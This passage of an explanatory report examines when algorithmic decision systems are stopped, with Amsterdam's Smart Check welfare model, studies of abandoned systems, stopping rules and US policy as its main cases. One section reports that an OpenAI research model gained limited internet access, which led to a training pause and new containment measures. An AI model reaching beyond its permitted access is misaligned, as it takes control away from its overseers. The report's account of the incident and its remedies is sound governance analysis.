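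This is good evidence, but about only one contest. The explanations came from families looking back, and people are good at finding reasons afterwards. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be generally hard to predict from long-running surveys, except when the forecast is very short-term or the outcome tends to repeat. Much of medicine falls under those exceptions. Sepsis Watch, for instance, forecasts only four hours ahead.

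New kinds of data may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958, and its predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. Irreducible error depends on which facts the model is given, and an essay contains facts that a questionnaire misses. But this result also comes from a single group of people, whose schooling was very different from today's.

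### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications shows how hard it can be to tell whether a concern will persist. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and city records. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes without notice. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

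The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a higher share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

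The model was an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that did well on tables of data. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. A score above 0.56 meant someone should investigate.

The city continued the project even though a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates opposed it. In March 2022, the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate and the experiment should stop.

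Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the first test, in which staff re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. The city chose this measure of fairness because it shows how the burden of needless investigations falls on each group. The disparity reversed on another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for the others.

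This conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious errors, and 20 of 100 in another. A model correctly flags three quarters of them, 30 in the first group and 15 in the second, and wrongly flags ten people in each. Each group has the same number of wrong flags, but these are 10 of 40 flags in the first group and 10 of 25 in the second. When applicants' error rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes can't be equal on every measure, so somebody has to choose which one matters.

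The city tried to repair the bias by reweighting the training data. For people of non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to past cases in which investigators had found fault and more weight to cases in which they had found none. It did the opposite for people of Western nationality. This seemed to work before the pilot.

| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
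|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The repair had side effects. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved one. (Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports they did not, in which case the comparison is with their earlier work.)

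In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

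### Which of Smart Check's faults were persistent?

The excessive flagging was probably fixable. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such records will overestimate how common wrongdoing is, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold for flagging someone.

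It is less clear whether the bias would have persisted. Suppose that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of them overall, roughly as in the first test. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that would mean 132 women and 108 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The city would have needed about 4,400 applications to detect such a gap reliably, which would have taken roughly eight months to a year at the pilot's pace. The team's request for 12 months was therefore reasonable, though checking smaller groups such as migrant women would have required far more data. The city could have run this test silently, as it did at first, without exposing anyone to a needless investigation.

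The training labels were a deeper problem because each one recorded an investigator's past judgement, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. Reweighting changes how much each judgement counts but can't identify which ones were wrong.

Interpretability didn't help Amsterdam find or correct the bias in its model. Anyone could see how each of the 15 features affected the score, which could explain why certain applicants scored high, and journalists used the model to work out how it would treat an imaginary applicant. But the city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could have done with an opaque model too. Nobody had independent evidence of how many points a previous benefit claim should add, whereas doctors could correct the asthma error because they already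 knew that asthma is dangerous.

Stopping was a defensible decision, because a model that doesn't improve on caseworkers offers no benefit to justify its risks. But stopping left a known bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

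The pilot also gives reason to be cautious about results from before deployment. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, still lists the model's advantages as more equal treatment and better judgement than a staff member's. Both claims predate the pilot, which contradicted them.

### The case against predicting individuals

Some researchers think that projects like this fail for reasons that no amount of care can remove. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. One example is the COMPAS court score. They identify seven recurring flaws:

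- An accurate prediction may not show which decision would improve matters.
- The recorded outcome may differ from what decision-makers care about.
- The people whom the model scores may differ from those in the training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Models can perform worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't solve this.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
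- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources. They argue that the flaws undermine all three claims, so the approach fails "on its own terms". They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws.

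Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right. Smart Check had several of these flaws even though Amsterdam tested it far more thoroughly than most organisations test their models. Its task, estimating whether an application was already wrong, was also easier in principle than predicting someone's future.

Poor predictability is a weaker reason to prefer people's predictions. A judge who detains a defendant without a risk score is also making a prediction, from data with the same gaps. Lundberg and colleagues expect human forecasts of people's lives to be inaccurate too. Poor predictability is therefore a reason to make fewer decisions that depend on a forecast, whether a person or a model makes it. For example, a court could send defendants reminders of their trial dates instead of trying to predict who will fail to appear.

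All four critics later co-wrote, with a larger group, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which takes a more practical line. It argues that researchers should judge a predictive system as a change of policy, by whether it improves people's lives. By that standard the record is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide student advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advising together with the data, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. In Wisconsin, an early warning system for school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect.

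### When a weak prediction is good enough

A prediction too weak to justify punishing anyone can still be used to decide whom to help. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study programmes that look for the people in greatest need, such as jobseekers likely to stay unemployed for a long time. They measure the share of those people that a programme finds, and assume that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm.

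Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population but can check only one person in five. If it picks people at random, it will find about 20% of those in need. A model that scores 0.2 on the scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge, about as weak as the best one for school grades, would find an estimated 41%, or about twice as many people.

The same formula can be used to decide what to improve next. Raising the model's score from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the share to 46%, while checking 30% of the population instead of 20% would increase it to 54%. The agency should therefore hire more caseworkers unless the extra checks cost more than twice as much as the better model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that expanding checks is usually the better choice, except when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Data on hundreds of thousands of German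 jobseekers support their result.

All this depends on false alarms being harmless. A jobseeker can decline an unnecessary offer of training, but a welfare applicant can't decline an investigation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who hadn't applied. Such a model could have many of the same faults, but its mistakes would do much less damage.

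### The cost of waiting

If a weak model's mistakes do little harm, waiting for a better one can be worse than using it, because the people at greatest risk may no longer be there when the better one is ready. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model.

Suppose a school has 100 pupils. Each year, 20 of them have a 40% chance of dropping out and the other 80 have a 5% chance. The school has 20 mentoring places, and a mentored pupil never drops out. If the school uses a rough prediction today, ten places go to high-risk pupils and ten to low-risk pupils, which prevents about 9.3 dropouts over three years. If it waits a year for a perfect prediction, about eight of the high-risk pupils will have left, and mentoring will prevent only about 8.5 dropouts in the remaining two years. Waiting would be better if the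 rough prediction identified only five high-risk pupils, since early mentoring would then prevent about 6.1 dropouts.

Shirali and colleagues find that the case for acting early gets stronger when risks are very unequal or when there are many places to give out. Their simple model assumes that each person's risk stays the same from year to year, and it concerns help that a programme's staff already know how to give. The finding doesn't support rushing out a machine learning model whose false alarms hurt people.

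### What should reopen a rejected project

Coston and colleagues say that organisations should keep re-evaluating whether a model's use is justified, because conditions change. The same applies to a decision not to use one. A team that rejects a model can record which fault led to the rejection and what evidence would show that the fault is gone.

A more powerful algorithm can reduce only the learning error, so it won't fix a fault outside the model. A higher AUC on the old labels is weak evidence of improvement, since a model can become better at reproducing investigators' prejudices. A new model is worth considering if it uses facts that the old one lacked, as a language model might by reading case notes. Lundberg and colleagues suggest a demanding test, in which the team registers the model's predictions before the outcomes happen and then compares them with the results. The new model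 should beat a simple baseline by enough to improve some decisions.

If the recorded outcomes were wrong, the team needs new labels. Amsterdam could have two investigators independently check the paperwork of a random sample of applications, without seeing each other's verdict or the model's score. This would show how often investigators disagree, and it would include people whom neither caseworkers nor the model would have flagged. It would be expensive because fraud is rare and the sample would need to be large. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about 90 frauds. The city could then train a new model on those labels and run it without using its scores in decisions, having chosen in advance a fairness measure and the largest gap it would tolerate.

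If using the model changes people's behaviour, the team can't tell from old records whether a repair has worked. It needs to test the whole service in a trial, and repeat the trial after people have had time to adapt.

Some objections don't depend on evidence of this kind. The council of benefit recipients thought the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and a fairer model would not have changed that. But the objection also applies to caseworkers who choose applicants to investigate based on suspicion, so a city that accepts it has to reconsider the investigations themselves.

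## How projects are stopped and who decides

Amsterdam's reasons for ending Smart Check are on the public record because the official who stopped it had to answer to a city council. Most organisations that drop a model explain very little, so researchers have had to work out the reasons from news reports, surveys of developers and interviews with managers.

### Two samples of abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, looked for abandoned systems in two places. One was the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its notes on how owners had responded for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" and found 143 entries. They removed 52, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only updated the system or had later restored it, which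 left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the database. Owners had dropped 77 of these (85%) after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and about 5% during a pilot.

The other source was an online survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. In the 28 usable responses, respondents described 12 systems that organisations had abandoned, 5 that they thought organisations should have stopped developing but had not, and 23 that they considered justified.

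The table shows how many systems had each type of problem. Most had more than one.

| Type of problem | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (17 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from the public, users or staff | 48 (45) | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 (37) | 1 |
| Development problems, such as poor performance | 26 (23) | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |
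| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 (10) | 9 |

(The paper's text and its summary table disagree on four of the database counts. The table's figures are in brackets.)

The two columns differ so much mainly because the samples were collected in different ways. The database depends on public reports, so it over-represents systems that were already in use and had caused a scandal. Journalists don't hear about a model that a team drops in its third month because the labels are unreliable. The survey reached people through LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists, so it over-represents the researchers' professional circles and projects that people were willing to describe. Many of these projects were ordinary business tools, such as software that summarises notifications for engineers. The survey column also includes the five systems that nobody stopped.

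Together, the two samples show that many projects end for reasons unrelated to ethics, but neither shows how often organisations abandon models or which reason is most common overall. Trade reports include similar cases from hospitals. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, their supplier of records software, had made redundant. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, MUSC Health in South Carolina was about to use a small vendor's tool for dealing with denials when it switched to Epic's version, which had come out sooner.

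The stated reason for stopping a system affects whether it comes back. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, had complained about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. If cost is the only recorded reason, someone may revive a system when computing gets cheaper without checking whether its other faults remain. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, one of them when there was "more time".

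Some teams also stopped later than they needed to. Two teams in the survey had trouble establishing the true answers for their cases but carried on until they had trained or evaluated a model. Another, which wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, stopped while still defining the problem because it could not measure what it wanted to predict. Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

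### Campaigns against systems already in use

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics had wanted to end, 16 of them outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place. Some of the 40 used machine learning and others followed hand-written rules. The campaigns tended to go through six stages, though some skipped stages or went back to earlier ones:

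1. Discovery. People learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a report made it public.
2. Diagnosis. Critics collect evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm for allocating care.
3. Dissemination. Critics take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
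4. Dialogue. The owner responds, sometimes with a denial. An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
5. Decision. The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or regulator forces the owner to stop.
6. Death. The owner phases the system out and decides what to do about the people it has already affected.

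Owners made most of the decisions to abandon projects, and they could act quickly under pressure. Oregon had been piloting a child welfare model for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and two weeks later the state decided to halt the pilot. Stopping a project through the courts took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care benefits spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

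In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why. Ending its use took three years and a court ruling, and officials then had to scramble for another way to allocate care. The state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. Hundreds of others who had lost care got nothing, and the algorithm's supplier paid none of the settlement.

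Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments and other organisations use on people who may not know about them. High-stakes systems are often used this way, so a hospital or welfare office shouldn't count on public complaints to reveal a bad model. A system abandoned in one place may also stay in use elsewhere. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing product PredPol, the company changed its name and kept selling to other cities.

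The researchers chose the 40 cases partly for how well the public record documented them, so the 24 abandonments among them do not give a success rate. The researchers also suspect that some owners had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

### Who can say no inside an agency

*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people, most of them directors, managers and developers, at three American public agencies. The researchers had approached 19 agencies, so the three that took part may be unusually open.

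One of these agencies built a model to help staff screen reports of possible child maltreatment but never used it because one director opposed it. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and had once been reported to child services. She assumed the algorithm would not have helped her family. The manager who told the story thought she was wrong, because the model would have rated her case as extremely low-risk.

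The agency could have checked the factual part of this disagreement by running the model on past reports about young minority parents and comparing its scores with what happened to the children. Without that test, the outcome depended on rank. Her experience was a good reason to run the test, but neither her experience nor the manager's confidence could settle whether the model was dangerous.

Front-line staff had much less say. Developers asked them to pilot finished tools, but they wanted to help decide what a model should predict and whether they could overrule it. One worker said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were short of time, unsure what the developers wanted, or afraid of offending them. A pilot that produces no complaints is therefore weak evidence that a tool works.

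A vendor can also limit what an agency can decide. A city councillor noticed that a tool for assessing roads favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods, but when the city asked why, the vendor refused to explain, saying the information was "proprietary". Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities, and found that decades-old purchasing practices shape which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards. An agency that wants to be able to stop a project should negotiate for access to test results and the right to end the contract early before it signs.

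### A cancer registry tool that stayed near 80%

A cancer registry is a database of cancer cases. Trained staff called registrars read each patient's medical record and enter details such as the type of tumour and how far it has spread, using standard codes. Researchers use the entries to count cancers and compare survival.

Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system in Omaha, tried an AI tool for its registry. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, October 2026) reports that the hospital system shelved the tool because its accuracy peaked near 80%.

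Gamble's *Inside Job* reports that the organisation had built and deployed more than 25 generative AI tools, at about one a month. Staff score each proposal on strategic fit, effect on safety, speed of implementation and financial return. The most senior executives, including the heads of medicine, nursing, finance and law, then vote on it. Michael Hasselberg, the executive in charge of this work, favours back-office tasks because a person can catch errors before they affect patients. In *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, he says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already done the expensive training, so trying out a tool, or giving one up, costs a hospital less.

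Dropping a back-office tool that is right four times out of five can be reasonable, because checking its output takes time. Suppose a registrar needs 10 minutes to code a case by hand, 8 minutes to check one that the tool has coded, and another 10 minutes to redo it if it is wrong. With one case in five wrong, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 minutes, so the tool saves no time. At 95% accuracy, the average would be 8.5 minutes.

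The result would be different if the registrar knew which cases to check. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autocoding Cancer* (2023) describes software, used by 13 American registries, that attaches a confidence flag to every report. Registrars fully review the low-confidence reports and only a sample of the others, and the software saves 46,000 hours of work a year. Suppose a tool marks 60 cases in 100 as high-confidence and gets 98% of those right, but only 53% of the other 40, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Registrars who code the 40 by hand and check six of the high-confidence cases would need about 450 minutes instead of 1,000, and would leave about one error in the registry. Before rejecting a tool for being only 80% accurate, a team should find out whether its errors are concentrated in cases it can identify in advance.

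Staff who understand a tool may also accept it sooner. BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research* says a registry tool was introduced quickly in British Columbia because registrars understood how it reached its decisions and so had confidence in it. The developers trained it on two years of records that registrars had already checked, then piloted it for about three months. This is the organisation's own account of its success, but it is plausible.

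Nebraska's decision makes more sense because accuracy had levelled off. If it had still been rising by a point a month, waiting would have been reasonable. Once accuracy plateaus, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the team has to look for a deeper cause, such as facts missing from the records or registrars who code the same case differently. If that cause would take a year to fix, the team can stop a low-stakes pilot with little loss and easily restart it later.

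### Writing the rule before the pilot

People who have spent years on a model usually find a reason to extend the project. A stopping rule set before anyone has seen the results makes this harder. The rule needs a measure, a threshold, a deadline, a named decision-maker and a fallback service. Without a deadline, a disappointing pilot can continue indefinitely, and without a named decision-maker, everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Arkansas had no fallback ready, which is why Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for one.

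*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) recommends a separate decision at each of three stages: internal validation, a limited pilot and wider use. It also argues that teams should check whether the institution, as well as the model, is ready. A hospital might have an accurate model but nobody with the time to investigate its errors.

Here is a sample rule for the limited pilot of a pneumonia model, which advises doctors on whom to send home:

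> The pilot covers the first 1,000 patients whom we send home after the model has rated them as low-risk. If 17 of them die or need intensive care within 14 days, we stop using the model that day. We also stop if we have not enrolled 1,000 patients by 30 June 2027. The chief nursing officer, who had no part in building or buying the model, applies this rule. Only the hospital board can overrule her, and it must publish its reasons. After a stop, doctors return to CURB-65 and their own judgement, which they will have kept using for one patient in ten throughout the pilot. If a reviewer finds that the model's advice contributed to a death, we pause the pilot. We restart after a pause or a stop only when a repair aimed at the cause has worked on patients whose records we did not use to make the repair.

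The threshold of 17 assumes that 1% of the patients whom doctors now send home die or need intensive care. A model that is just as safe would have about 10 such cases among 1,000 patients, and a 3% chance of reaching 17. A model that doubles the risk would have about 20, and a 78% chance of reaching 17. A threshold of 14 would stop the dangerous model more than 90% of the time, but it would also stop about one sound model in seven. The hospital has to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of stopping a sound one, and it will do this more honestly before it knows the count.

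Staff can check this count every day without increasing the chance of a false alarm, because it can only go up. Checking a percentage daily would increase that chance, because it may cross the limit after a few bad days and then fall back. With a very dangerous model, the count would also reach the limit early. If 5% of patients came to harm, it would reach the limit of 17 after about 340 patients.

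### What the American texts require

The best-known official advice on stopping is in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the American standards agency. When a system's risks are unacceptable, it advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment until they can sufficiently manage those risks. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk.

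Few people would disagree with the clause, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is unacceptable. It has no number or date that an outsider could use to show that a team should already have stopped. A hospital could cite the clause as its reason for having a stopping rule and write the details itself.

NIST says that it is revising the framework, and that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those topics are unrelated to the clause on ceasing development, but until the new version appears, nobody can be sure that it will keep the clause.

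In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must have a plan for suspending such a system if it performs badly, until the agency has fixed it. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that an agency must also discontinue systems that lack the minimum safeguards, unless it issues a waiver. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and staff training.

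The deadline for complying with this rule was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had met the requirements, some still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Others had reclassified some of their uses of AI.

Reclassification may be legitimate, since an agency can find that it mislabelled a harmless tool as high-impact. But the definition also makes it easy for an agency to avoid that label by saying that a model's output is not a principal basis for a decision because an employee signs off on it, even if the employee almost never disagrees. Testing whether staff catch the model's errors would be a better guide than whether they sign off.

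The memorandum is closer to a usable stopping rule than the NIST clause because it sets a date and specifies what must happen after it. But an agency can meet the memorandum's requirements through procedures such as testing a model, assessing its impact and training staff, even if the model makes worse decisions than the staff did. The sector standards for safety equipment are stricter because they limit how often a system may fail.

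### A pause with changes before and after

A developer can also pause work temporarily. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

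These are good conditions for resuming because they address the cause of the incident and people can check them. An engineer can confirm that a training cluster has no live connection, or time a halt order. A promise to "strengthen safety culture" would have been much harder to check.

The weakness of this pause is that OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them, and had a commercial interest in restarting. For this reason, the sample rule for the hospital gives the decision to someone outside the project, although that person, the chief nursing officer, is still an employee. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, had reported an earlier pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August and which halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Two pauses so close together could mean that the first did not fix an underlying problem, or that OpenAI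 had become more willing to stop.

### When the supplier refuses and the buyer objects

Unlike OpenAI, which was stopping its own work, Anthropic tried to restrict how a customer, the Pentagon, used its model. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

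Both sides have a reasonable case. A developer may know better than its customers where a model fails, and a drug company can decline to market a drug for a use that nobody has tested. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk, and any buyer that depends on a model has some reason to share that concern. A hospital, for example, would be in trouble if a supplier changed or withdrew its triage model during a flu epidemic.

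The courts have disagreed so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument about the company's influence over its models (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

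Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, so they offer little guidance on when a model is too dangerous to use. They do affect who may make that judgement. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks being treated as a security threat, at least when the customer is the American military. Some suppliers may therefore stop asking for limits.

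The government's argument is much stronger against a supplier that cuts off a customer without warning than against one that states its limits before the sale, when the buyer can accept them or go elsewhere. A hospital can guard against a sudden withdrawal by asking for a long notice period and keeping its fallback service working.
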